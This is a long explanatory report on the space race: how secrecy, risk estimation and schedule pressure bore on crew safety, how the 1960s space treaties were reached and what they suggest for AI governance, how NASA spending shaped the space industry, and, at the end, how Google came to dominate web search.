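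The Soviet government announced Komarov's death and blamed the parachute, but did not reveal that the earlier tests had failed. It gave American engineers a fuller account of Soyuz 11 while the two countries were preparing their 1975 joint flight. Soviet engineers could still find and correct faults, but secrecy mainly stopped outsiders from learning from them or asking why managers had approved Komarov's flight.

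In March 1961, Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber. The Soviet press first reported the accident in 1986. Earlier news of it might have helped NASA, but perhaps would not have prevented the Apollo fire, because American laboratories had already had several fires in similar chambers and NASA had not drawn the right conclusion from them.

Later history does not show that openness alone keeps crews safe. No crew has died on a Soyuz since 1971, while the United States lost 14 people on two space shuttles. The shuttle was a more complicated vehicle, and Soyuz changed only gradually over decades of use. The two programmes differed in money, equipment and goals as well as secrecy, so comparing them can't show how much each difference affected safety.

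### Engineering judgement and numbers

NASA's engineers searched for hazards systematically, but for a long time made little use of probabilities. One of their main methods was failure modes and effects analysis, in which an engineer lists the parts of a system, the ways each can fail and what would happen if it did. If one failure could kill the crew, the designers change the part, add a backup or justify the risk to a review board. Pate-Cornell and Dillon (2001) describe the method as a first step towards probabilistic risk analysis, in which analysts also work out which combinations of failures lead to an accident and how likely each combination is.

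According to Pate-Cornell and Dillon, NASA was open to numerical risk estimates early in Apollo, but pessimistic results discouraged it. The best-known account is a 1989 *IEEE Spectrum* article by Trudy Bell and Karl Esch, which reported that General Electric had put the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely at less than 5%, and that NASA's administrator stopped further work of this kind because the figures could do irreparable harm. Jones (2019), in *Program Promotion Can Distort Space Systems Engineering and Deny Risk*, also writes that NASA gave up risk analysis because its predictions seemed too pessimistic and might damage the programme.

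There is fairly good evidence that pessimistic estimates discouraged NASA, but the 5% figure is not well supported because it comes from a magazine article written about twenty years later. In another version, 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely, which implies that about 9% of missions would succeed.

An honest analyst could easily have arrived at such a low number. If a mission needs 1,000 parts to work and each works independently 99.7% of the time, the mission succeeds only 5% of the time. If each part works 99.99% of the time, the mission succeeds 90% of the time. Early in a programme, nobody has enough test data to tell these two cases apart. Six of Apollo's seven attempts to land succeeded, and the seventh crew came home alive. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least six landings in seven attempts would be about one in ten million. Either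 the estimate was far too low or the engineers greatly improved the spacecraft afterwards.

NASA made the opposite error with the shuttle. Before the Challenger accident, its managers put the chance of a fatal accident at 1 in 100,000 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, compared this with the record of solid-fuel rockets. He thought careful work might get the failure rate of one rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000, and each shuttle used two. NASA officials argued that the chance of success had to be very close to 1 because the shuttle carried people, and Feynman asked whether this was an estimate or a requirement.

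Later analyses put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, and NASA lost two in 135 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing at least one over those 135 flights would have been about 0.14%.

Jones goes further and argues that the shuttle was unnecessarily dangerous because NASA had abandoned risk analysis. That may be part of the explanation, but tight budgets and the Air Force's requirements also shaped the design. NASA's engineers also didn't need an accurate probability to identify the part that destroyed Challenger. They had already listed the booster rocket joint as one whose failure could kill the crew, and managers had waived the rule that required a working backup. A credible estimate of the risk might have made that waiver harder to defend.

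### Did the race cause the deaths?

There were signs of haste before the Apollo fire. At 5:30 p.m. on the day before the test, planners issued a 209-page revision of its procedures, and added four more pages the next morning. Managers went ahead on a spoken agreement although nobody had completed and signed the required checklist. But the Board concluded that the revisions had not contributed to the accident. The oxygen, the nylon and the inward-opening hatch did contribute, and all three were part of a design that engineers had settled well before the test. Pure oxygen saved weight, and cabin pressure would have helped keep the hatch sealed in space.

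In most of the race models described earlier, competitors know how much safety they are giving up. NASA's managers did not know they were taking this risk. A race can cause such ignorance by leaving people too little time to look for hazards, but it is hard to say whether NASA would have noticed this one if the Apollo programme had been slower. Soyuz 1 fits the models better, because its managers knew about the failed tests and launched anyway.

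After these accidents, both countries stopped flying crews for well over a year, although neither had yet won the race to the Moon. NASA could wait partly because Kennedy had asked for a safe return as well as a landing, so a mission that killed its crew would not have met his goal. NASA also had until the end of 1969, and Komarov's death soon made it less likely that the Soviet Union would get ahead during the delay.

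Competition probably still affected how much risk NASA took. In 1968, it decided to send Apollo 8 around the Moon on the first Saturn V to carry people, even though engines had failed on the rocket's previous flight. One reason was that the lunar lander was late, so the crew could not test it as planned. Another was that American intelligence suggested cosmonauts might soon make the same trip, though it is hard to tell how much this counted. The flight went well, but Apollo 8 had no lander, so an oxygen tank explosion like the one on Apollo 13 in 1970 would have killed the crew if it had happened on the way to the Moon. The Apollo 13 crew survived by using their lander as a lifeboat.

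The shuttle accidents show that schedule pressure can be dangerous even without a race to the Moon. NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against flying in such cold weather because the rubber seals might not work. NASA officials objected to this advice, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. The shuttle did compete with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites, but nobody could win that competition by launching on a particular day.

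Columbia broke up during re-entry in February 2003, after foam had damaged its wing during launch. Managers had turned down engineers' requests for images of the damage. They were also trying to meet a deadline of 19 February 2004 for launching a section of the International Space Station. By then Russia was NASA's partner in the station, and the deadline came from NASA's own promises to the White House and Congress about cost and schedule.

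A rival is therefore only one possible source of schedule pressure, though it may be one that is particularly hard to relieve. NASA could have launched its section of the station a few months late without losing the station, but a country that delays a Moon landing may lose the chance to be first.

### The safety panel and the return to the Moon

NASA is again trying to reach the Moon before a rival. Smith (2026) reports in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, is determined to land astronauts before China does and before President Trump leaves office in January 2029.

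In February 2026, the safety panel called the plan for the first landing, Artemis III, high risk. The crew would have had to rely on a new lander, new spacesuits and refuelling in space, all for the first time, on a mission to the Moon's south pole, where nobody has ever landed. The panel objected to this "stacking of firsts" and wanted to keep schedule pressure from overriding work to reduce the risk. It concluded that the mission could not go ahead "with appropriate margins of safety", as quoted in SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*.

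NASA announced changes to the plan in February and March 2026, according to GAO, the auditing office of Congress. Artemis III will now stay in Earth orbit, where its crew will practise docking with test versions of the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers. The change removes much of the risk that worried the panel, though the timing alone does not prove that the panel's advice prompted it.

The first landing has moved to Artemis IV, planned for 2028, and in October the panel said it would formally recommend re-examining that mission too. According to Smith, NASA requires each lander to make one uncrewed landing and restart its engine, but not to take off and return to lunar orbit. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said SpaceX's lander would need 22 launches to supply its fuel. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, disputed this and put the number at six to eight. SpaceX has not yet shown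 that it can transfer supercold fuel in space, and plans to try in early 2027.

The comparison with Apollo is partly favourable to the new plan. NASA never landed an Apollo lander on the Moon without a crew before Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin used one, but it had fired the engine that would lift them off the surface on three earlier missions, two in Earth orbit and one near the Moon.

The day after the panel's October meeting, NASA (2026) confirmed that it still planned to land in 2028. Isaacman said the campaign "must move with urgency" because strategic competitors were pursuing a permanent presence beyond Earth. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that NASA will wait for test results before choosing between the two landers. NASA can therefore use the other lander if one is not ready, but if neither is, Isaacman will have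 to choose between keeping the 2028 date and doing more tests.

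## How space rivals agreed on common rules

During their race to the Moon, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several things that neither would do in space, and soon afterwards on who would pay if a satellite fell on another country. They negotiated most of these rules between 1963 and 1972, and the rules are still in force, but the two countries never agreed on how safe a spacecraft had to be.

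### The test ban and the first resolutions

The United States began proposing limits before anyone had reached space. In early 1957, it suggested international inspection of space tests, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, a short history published with the text of the Outer Space Treaty. The Soviet Union, which was testing its first intercontinental missile and preparing Sputnik, did not accept. In 1960, President Eisenhower proposed applying the principles of the Antarctic Treaty to space. That treaty, signed the year before, had reserved Antarctica for peaceful purposes and frozen territorial claims there. The Soviet Union would agree to reserve space for peaceful purposes only if the United States also gave up its foreign missile bases. Western governments refused because they thought this would upset the military balance.

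Nuclear tests gave both sides a reason to compromise. In July 1962, the United States exploded a bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the radiation disabled several satellites. The Cuban missile crisis followed in October. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal because the governments could not agree on how many inspections they would need to tell small tests from earthquakes. The treaty reduced the fallout over both rivals' own people and the danger to their own satellites, while letting them continue to develop weapons through underground tests.

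After the test ban, the Soviet Union stopped linking an agreement on outer space to the issue of foreign bases. On 19 September 1963, its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the United Nations General Assembly that his country wanted an agreement to ban nuclear weapons in orbit. The American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, said the United States had no intention of putting such weapons there. On 17 October, the Assembly unanimously called on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space.

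In December, the Assembly adopted a declaration of legal principles, under which no country could claim territory in space and each was responsible for what its citizens did there. These resolutions were not binding, but they were useful drafts. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was largely based on the December declaration, according to the UN space office's page *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*.

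### Kennedy's offer of a joint expedition

On 20 September 1963, the day after Gromyko's speech, President Kennedy went much further. He asked the General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be a matter of national competition, and proposed that the two countries consider going together. He had already raised the idea with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in June 1961, less than two weeks after asking Congress to commit the United States to a landing. Khrushchev replied that disarmament had to come first.

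The Soviet government never formally answered the 1963 offer. Many members of Congress had voted for Apollo to beat the Soviet Union and did not want to pay for a shared flight. Congress soon barred NASA from spending its new budget on a joint landing without Congress's consent. On 12 November, Kennedy nevertheless told James Webb, NASA's administrator, to prepare proposals for working with the Soviet Union, including on the Moon. Ten days later, Kennedy was assassinated. Khrushchev's son Sergei said decades later that his father had been coming round to the idea, but this is one man's memory of private conversations. Nikita Khrushchev lost power in October 1964.

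Even if both leaders had lived and stayed in office, the plan would have been hard to carry out. Engineers planning a joint flight would have had to study each other's rockets, which were closely related to the missiles that each country aimed at the other. The Americans would also have learned how far behind the Soviet Union was. Its government did not approve a lunar landing programme until August 1964, so in 1963 there was no Soviet counterpart to Apollo. Keeping bombs out of orbit was easier, because each side only had to refrain from putting them there and neither had to reveal its technology.

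### The Outer Space Treaty

On 16 June 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft treaty. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. The United States accepted the wider scope. By December, negotiators had also settled their differences over visits to bases on the Moon, reports on space activities and the use of military staff and equipment. The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967.

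The text, which the United Nations (2002) reprints with the other space treaties, is only a few pages long. It makes space free for all states to explore and forbids any state to claim the Moon or any other part of space as its territory. It also makes each state responsible for its companies as well as its government agencies, and liable for damage by objects it launches. The military rules are much stricter on the Moon than in orbit:

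| | In orbit around the Earth | On the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Tests of other weapons | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Military bases | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Military personnel | Allowed | Allowed for peaceful purposes |

Each side gained protection against losing the race. In 1966, neither could be certain who would reach the Moon first, and the treaty barred the winner from claiming it or building a military base there. Both could also keep using the spy satellites they already relied on. The Soviet Union could keep its secrecy, because the treaty requires states to report on their space activities only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". It could sign without disclosing the failed Soyuz tests that preceded Vladimir Komarov's death. The United States secured a right to visit any Soviet base on the Moon, on condition that it opened its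 own.

The Soviet Union soon tested how much the treaty allowed. In November 1967, a month after it took effect, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union seemed to be developing a weapon that would enter orbit and then drop a nuclear warhead. He said this would not break the treaty, because the warhead would come down before completing a full orbit. The treaty also permitted weapons that destroy satellites, which both countries went on to develop.

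### Rescue and liability

The Rescue Agreement, which opened for signature in April 1968, turned a general promise to help astronauts into specific duties. If a foreign crew makes an emergency landing on a country's territory, that country must notify the launching state and the United Nations, rescue the crew and return them safely and promptly. It must also recover and return a fallen spacecraft at the launching state's request and expense. The agreement took effect on 3 December 1968, less than three weeks before Apollo 8 left for the Moon. Both rivals were sending people over much of the world, so each could expect to need help from the other or from a country friendly to the other. The agreement also gave them less reason to worry that another country would hold a crew for questioning or keep secret hardware.

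The Liability Convention followed in 1972. It requires a launching state to pay for any damage its spacecraft causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if the state has done nothing wrong. If its satellite hits another state's satellite in space, it pays only when it was at fault. The victim's government makes the claim through diplomats. If the two states have not settled within a year, either can demand a three-member commission. Each state appoints one member, and they choose the chairman together.

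Countries without rockets had the most to gain from this convention, since they faced the risk of falling debris without launching anything. Each superpower gained the right to claim compensation from the other, but kept the final say on what it would pay. The commission's decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith.

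In January 1978, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million without accepting liability. The rule for collisions in space has been harder to use. When a dead Russian satellite destroyed a working American one in 2009, neither government made a claim.

### Why agreement was possible

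Only two countries had to agree. When the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature, France had already put a satellite into orbit with its own rocket, but only the United States and the Soviet Union could launch people or heavy weapons. The treaty needed five ratifications to take effect, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Other countries mattered little at first. According to the U.S. Department of State's list of parties, France ratified the treaty in 1970, and China joined at the end of 1983, more than 13 years after launching its first satellite.

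Both rivals also feared nuclear weapons in orbit, and neither lost much by giving them up. A bomb in orbit is above its target only at certain times and is harder to maintain than a missile in a silo. The treaty did not restrict those missiles, although their warheads would pass through space on the way to their targets, and neither side made a comparable promise about any weapon it depended on.

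Each side could check much of what the other did without entering its territory, because large rockets are hard to hide and radar can track objects in orbit. American officials judged that their tracking systems could detect both, so they supported the resolution of October 1963 even though it had no provisions for inspection. The United States still accepted some risk, because radar cannot show whether a satellite contains a bomb. But a country would have needed many armed satellites to gain a military advantage, and that many unexplained launches would have been suspicious.

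Private companies had less at stake than they do now, though AT&T, the American telephone company, had paid for the communications satellite Telstar, which NASA launched in 1962. The Soviet Union at first wanted to reserve space for governments, but the United States objected. They compromised by allowing companies to operate in space under a state's "authorization and continuing supervision." Companies could easily accept the treaty because it gave their satellites a legal basis and threatened none of their existing businesses.

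All four conditions made it easier to forbid nuclear weapons in orbit than to settle questions that nobody faced yet. The treaties do not define where space begins, and they have no detailed rules on debris or who may sell minerals from the Moon. A state can ask for consultations if it suspects that another state's plans would interfere with its own activities, but the Outer Space Treaty provides no court or penalty. *Governing Outer Space* (2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes the current rules as badly equipped for today's commercial and military activity and argues that cooperation has withered since the space race.

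### The Moon Agreement

In December 1979, the General Assembly tried to settle the question of minerals by adopting a fifth space treaty, the Moon Agreement. It calls the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind" and says that no state, company or person can own resources still in the ground. Scientists may take samples, and missions may use local materials to support themselves. When mining is about to become feasible, the parties must set up an international system to manage it and share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that helped explore the Moon.

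The United States, the Soviet Union and China never joined the Moon Agreement, and France and India signed but did not ratify it. The agreement took effect in 1984, but by 2024 it had fewer than 20 parties. The Outer Space Treaty had 116, according to the Secure World Foundation (2025), which studies space policy.

American diplomats helped negotiate the Moon Agreement, but the L5 Society, a group of space-settlement enthusiasts, campaigned against it, arguing that it would discourage private investment. The Senate never voted on it. The agreement was also a poor deal for the leading space powers. Under the Outer Space Treaty, each had given up a claim to the Moon in return for its rival doing the same. The Moon Agreement called for them to share future profits with countries that had no rockets and so had nothing similar to give up.

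Governments are still arguing about lunar resources. The United States has promoted the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that treat mining as compatible with the Outer Space Treaty. SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026) reports that 60 countries had signed by January 2026, but Russia and China are not among them. At the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026), a working group said it hoped to reach consensus on recommended principles by 2027.

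### A blank sheet?

Verity Harding, the former head of policy at Google DeepMind, thinks the Outer Space Treaty shows that rivals can agree on rules for a new technology before they know where it will lead. In *Lessons from history*, Harding (2020) considers the treaty's narrow scope a strength. Governments settled what they could instead of trying to foresee everything, so a framework was in place when the first astronauts landed on the Moon. In her 2024 book, *AI Needs You*, she calls AI "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms", as space was in the mid-twentieth century.

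Simon Chesterman, the law professor who wrote *Silicon Sovereigns*, replies in a footnote that neither space nor AI was ever truly a blank slate. He cites an article on the role of custom in space law. In international law, customary rules arise when states behave in a certain way and come to regard doing so as a legal duty.

Negotiators of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty had existing law and practice to build on. Sputnik had crossed many countries without permission and their governments had not objected, so a right to fly satellites over other countries was taking shape well before 1967. Negotiators could also borrow from the Antarctic Treaty and the UN Charter. This does little to weaken Harding's main argument that rivals can agree early. Existing law probably made it easier for them to do so.

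Harding also overstates what the treaty did when she writes that it made space belong to the world and not to any one nation or company. It only says that no nation can claim territory in space and that exploration should benefit everyone. Her description better fits the Moon Agreement, which the main space powers rejected. American presidents proposed limits for six years without success until the Soviet government changed its position, yet she gives much of the credit to political leadership, particularly that of Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson. The treaty does make governments responsible for private companies, though it has no detailed rules for their business, so she is too hard on it when she says it does not account for them.

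Harding has more recently offered the space race as an alternative to the idea of an AI arms race. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she says the space race shows how diplomacy can turn a dangerous rivalry into rules that benefit everyone. This is partly right, but the treaty did not slow the race to the Moon or require either side to test its spacecraft more carefully. It limited what the winner could do afterwards, which made defeat less threatening. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more precautions when they mind a rival's success less, but there is no good evidence that the treaty had this effect on NASA or the Soviet programme.

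Chesterman suggests that limits on weapons of mass destruction would have been a better example than the space race. The two overlap, since the Outer Space Treaty's clearest prohibition is on such weapons. But he points out that when Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology in 1953, people were still living with the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In January 2026, Chesterman thought there was no comparable evidence of harm from AI. If he is right, governments have less reason to compromise over AI than they had over nuclear weapons in space.

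The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on regulating AI in March 2024. Like the space resolutions of 1963, it is not binding, but it could still lead to a treaty. It calls on states not to use AI systems that pose undue risks to human rights. Governments could disagree in good faith about whether a particular system poses such risks, whereas in 1963 both sides knew what it meant to put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

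## How the space race shaped the space industry

The space race spending of the 1960s did not last, although the treaties from that decade are still in force. NASA was the main customer on the American side, and it hired private companies to build most of what a Moon landing needed. These companies grew very quickly, but they had no other buyers for lunar landers once NASA had bought enough.

### One customer

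T. Keith Glennan, NASA's first administrator, preferred contractors because he disliked adding to the government payroll and thought the contracts would strengthen the economy. According to a 2023 draft of *Moonshot*, a paper by the economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley, employment at NASA's contractors rose from 30,500 to 376,700 between 1960 and 1965, while the agency's own staff grew from 10,200 to 34,300. Ten firms received nearly 70% of the contract money in 1965. Members of Congress were unhappy that most of the money went to a handful of states, and NASA answered that it chose contractors for their competence, not their location.

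Early contracts usually repaid a company's costs and added a fee, because nobody could predict what a lunar lander would cost. The companies risked little of their own money, so they could start work quickly but had little reason to look for cheaper methods.

The *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* lists how much money Congress allowed NASA to commit each fiscal year. Fiscal years then began in July, so the first Moon landing, in July 1969, fell in fiscal 1970.

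| Fiscal year | NASA budget (millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 331 | NASA opens |
| 1961 | 964 | Kennedy proposes the Moon landing |
| 1963 | 3,673 | Last Mercury flight |
| 1965 | 5,250 | First Gemini flights with crews |
| 1967 | 4,966 | Apollo 1 fire |
| 1969 | 3,991 | Apollo 7 to Apollo 10 |
| 1970 | 3,746 | First two Moon landings |

By the year of the first Moon landing, NASA's budget had fallen 29% from its peak. Developing the rockets and spacecraft cost more than flying them, and the government also needed money for the Vietnam War. In August 1968, almost a year before the landing, NASA decided to build no more Saturn V rockets after the fifteenth. Contractors therefore began to lose work before the race ended, when NASA had nearly finished buying.

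NASA's actual spending lagged slightly behind its budget. It rose from 0.9% of all federal spending in 1961 to 4.4% in 1966, then fell to 1.9% in 1970 and stayed between 0.75% and 1% for the last quarter of the 20th century. In 2025 it was about 0.35%, according to The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. The White House proposed a 2026 budget for NASA that would have been its smallest since 1961, adjusted for inflation, but the proposal failed.

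### Chips and communications satellites

Government purchases had a more lasting effect where a product had other uses. An integrated circuit, or chip, combines many electronic components on a small piece of silicon. Early chips were far too expensive for most commercial equipment, but the designers of spacecraft and missiles would pay a high price to save weight and power. Their orders let manufacturers produce chips in volume and learn to make them with fewer defects, which lowered the price for other buyers.

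The government's share of the early chip market is less clear. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) says that the Apollo and Minuteman programmes used more than 95% of all chips made in 1965. That figure is probably too high. In a 1971 book on the semiconductor industry, the economist John Tilton put the government's share at 72% in 1965 and 37% in 1968. He also reported that the average price of a chip fell from $50 in 1962 to $2.33 in 1968. Minuteman was a nuclear missile, so the arms race deserves some of the credit that people give to Apollo.

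Several companies sold chips to the government, and none got a legal monopoly. Congress took the opposite approach to communications satellites. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, wanted to follow its Telstar satellite with a whole system. Many politicians opposed extending its dominance into space, but they wanted an American-led system before the Soviet Union could offer one. The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 called for a global system "as expeditiously as practicable" and provided for a new private company, Comsat, to run the American part of it.

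Comsat was an unusual compromise in which telephone and telegraph companies could own up to half of the shares and the public could buy the rest. Each group elected six directors, and the President appointed three. A few senators filibustered the bill to create Comsat because they thought it gave away technology that taxpayers had paid for, and the Senate voted to end a filibuster for the first time since 1927.

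Comsat sold its shares in 1964 and managed Intelsat, an international partnership that put its first satellite into orbit in April 1965. For about two decades, Comsat was the only American company that could sell international satellite capacity through Intelsat. Regulators opened the domestic market to competitors in 1972 but did not allow rival international systems until the 1980s. The rivalry with the Soviet Union thus helped to produce a monopoly, but because Congress had created it by law, the government could end it without waiting for a better competitor to appear.

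### What the spending did for local industry

It is hard to test whether Apollo made the wider economy more productive, because NASA gave contracts to firms and places that were already good at advanced engineering and might have grown anyway. Politicians who call for a new "moonshot" often assume that Apollo had this effect.

Kantor and Whalley searched American patents from before 1958 for technology similar to that described in declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology. This let them identify which industries in which counties already had skills that a space programme would need, regardless of what NASA later decided to buy. They combined the patents with NASA's contract records and with manufacturing censuses from 1947 to 1992. The 2023 draft of their paper covers 19 industries in 86 urban counties.

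Electronics is a good example because electronics and transport equipment together received nearly 90% of NASA's manufacturing contracts. Kantor and Whalley compared the growth of electronics in counties with many space-related patents and counties with few. They then subtracted the same difference for industries that had little to do with space, in case the counties with many patents were growing faster for some other reason. In the draft, they found no meaningful difference in trends before the space race.

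In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that employment, capital and value added (the value of output minus materials) in the favoured industries grew by something like 35% to 50% relative to other places and industries. But he and Whalley found no benefit to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. Firms employed more people and produced more without becoming measurably more productive, and the effects were not much larger by the early 1990s, when new technology would have had time to spread.

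For every extra dollar NASA spent, local output rose by about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The draft had put the figure at $1.60, close to the $1.80 found in a survey of other local studies. Such a large revision is a reason to be cautious about the exact number. But neither version found that space spending raised output more than other public spending, and the abstract of the published *Moonshot* calls the economic effects "only modest".

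Because the study compares counties, it could miss a benefit that reached the whole country, such as cheaper chips that helped factories in every county equally. It also leaves out services, other countries, and NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres, where more of the basic science took place. The study is good evidence against large local benefits from Moon contracts, but weaker evidence against the claim that Apollo sped up computing.

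Kantor thinks the space programme mostly combined and accelerated existing ideas. Whalley suggests judging it by how much people valued sending someone to the Moon and back. This is sensible because Kennedy set that as the goal, rather than higher factory productivity.

### From several rocket makers to SpaceX

The rockets that launched American satellites after Apollo came largely from missile programmes. General Dynamics made Atlas, Douglas made Delta and Martin made Titan. In the 1970s, NASA planned to replace them all with the space shuttle, so their makers had little reason to invest in successors. After the Challenger accident in 1986, the government stopped using the shuttle for most commercial satellites and needed the older rockets again.

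When the Cold War ended, military budgets fell and the Defense Department encouraged its suppliers to merge. By 1997, Lockheed Martin owned the Atlas and Titan rockets and Boeing owned the Delta. Demand for commercial launches was then much lower than both companies had expected, and in 2006 they combined their rocket businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). The Defense Department supported the merger because it wanted to keep two kinds of rocket available, even if one company sold both. For most of the following decade, ULA had almost no American competition for launching large military satellites.

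SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, has become far more dominant than ULA ever was. According to Jalopnik's *SpaceX Was Over Half Of All Orbital Rocket Launches Worldwide In 2025*, the company made 165 of the world's 320 attempts to reach orbit that year. Space Daily's *SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9 rockets into orbit in 2025* (2026) puts its share of American launches at about 85%. ULA launched six rockets, according to Black Enterprise's *SpaceX’s Market Share In The Commercial Space Launch Industry* (2026).

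SpaceX's share is even larger by weight. According to the data firm Kadoa's *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026), SpaceX launched 81% of all the payload mass that reached orbit in 2025. Figures for 2026 conflict. A Russian news report, *Аномалия в матрице* (2026), puts SpaceX's total at nearly 2,000 of about 2,400 tonnes by mid-October, or roughly 80%, while Kadoa counts only 1,683 tonnes for SpaceX by 14 November.

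These shares overstate SpaceX's dominance in launching satellites for others, because it is its own biggest customer. In 2025, 123 of its launches carried satellites for Starlink, its own internet service, so a rival could win all of SpaceX's other customers and still launch fewer rockets. Excluding Starlink launches, SpaceX made about 60% of American launches and a fifth of the world's.

### How much goes back to the 1960s?

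Boeing's early lead in the space industry did not keep it ahead of SpaceX. Boeing was a major Apollo contractor and later bought the space businesses of two others, North American and McDonnell Douglas. In 2014, NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX first did so in 2020. After a troubled test flight of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft in 2024, its two astronauts stayed at the station for more than nine months. Smith (2026) reports in *Next Crewed Boeing Starliner Flight Not Until 2028* that Starliner will not carry another crew until 2028 at the earliest.

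SpaceX's lead has more recent causes. The company learned to land and reuse the first stage of its rocket, the most expensive part, and recovered a stage 162 times in 2025. Starlink then created enough demand for launches that SpaceX could fly its reusable rockets often. A competitor that flies six times a year has to spread the cost of its factories and launch sites over far fewer flights.

SpaceX inherited some things from Apollo. It launches from the pad that Apollo 11 used, and its engines use a type of fuel injector that flew on the lunar lander. The most important inheritance was probably NASA as a customer. SpaceX was close to bankruptcy in 2008, when NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract for 12 cargo flights to the International Space Station. The contract fixed the price in advance, so SpaceX could keep what it saved by building cheaply.

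The 1960s left the United States with a launch industry that depended heavily on government orders, which gave later officials much influence over how many companies survived. In 2006 they accepted a merger between the two main suppliers, and two years later they paid for a new competitor, SpaceX, whose dominance has little to do with the space race itself.

### Passengers without federal safety rules

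As a customer, NASA can also require a company to meet NASA's safety standards. For a spacecraft that carries NASA astronauts to the station, the estimated risk of the crew dying must be no more than 1 in 270. No equivalent federal standard covers private passengers, because Congress has largely barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing one.

The ban dates from 2004, the year of the first private crewed spaceflight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), Congress wanted companies to develop their spacecraft without the burden of early regulation. Congress called for a "learning period" of about eight years and has extended it several times. It now expires on 1 January 2028, according to the FAA's *Human Space Flight* page.

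Until then, a company must give passengers written notice of the risks, its vehicle's safety record and the fact that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Passengers also have to give up most rights to sue. The FAA can still protect people on the ground and set requirements for crew training and health. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency proposed changes to its rules on re-entry risks and on how to end a flight that goes wrong. A wider overhaul of launch licensing is due in 2027.

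The law lets the FAA write a passenger-safety rule after a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. The FAA has had one clear opportunity to do so, in 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight, killing one pilot and injuring the other. The accident investigators did not recommend a new rule, and the FAA did not make one.

By May 2025, this was the only catastrophic failure in 36 American commercial suborbital flights with people aboard, a rate of 2.8%. None of the 15 commercial flights to orbit had failed catastrophically. With so few suborbital flights, the true risk per flight could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 14%. The record therefore cannot show whether companies have learned enough to do without rules.

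The Congressional Research Service also describes a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that companies have a strong reason to avoid accidents, which could drive away customers and lead to regulation. But RAND also found that companies may be reluctant to share what they learn from mishaps in case it helps competitors. This weakens the argument for a learning period, since a company can only learn from another's near miss if it hears about it.

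The FAA told Congress in 2023 that it was ready to start work on passenger safety rules, while the main industry groups wanted more time. Congress sided with the industry in December 2024 and extended the ban on such rules, so the FAA cannot propose one before 2028. The FAA had expected to need about five years, from April 2023, to consult companies and finish a rule. Passengers will therefore probably fly without federal safety standards for some time after the ban ends, even if Congress does not extend it again.

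## How one company came to dominate web search

In the late 1990s, more than a dozen search services competed for American users. By 2009, Google answered 80% of the country's queries. Unlike with rocket makers, no government customer decided how many search companies would survive. Google won its users with better results, then spent much of its advertising revenue to become the default search engine in other companies' browsers and phones. These payments were central to the court ruling against Google in August 2024. Economists have also run an experiment to measure how much of Google's share comes from defaults and how much from quality.

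### Better results

Early search engines ranked pages mainly by the words on them, so a website's owner could move up by repeating popular words. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, used the links between pages to rank them, a method they called PageRank. It is based on an imaginary person who clicks on links at random and jumps to a random page 15% of the time. A page's score is the probability of finding this person there.

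Suppose the web has only three pages. Page A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links only to A. A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores 0.39 and B only 0.21, because C passes its high score to A alone, while A splits its score between B and C. Repeating a word on a page does not raise the page's score, and a link from an obscure page raises it only a little.

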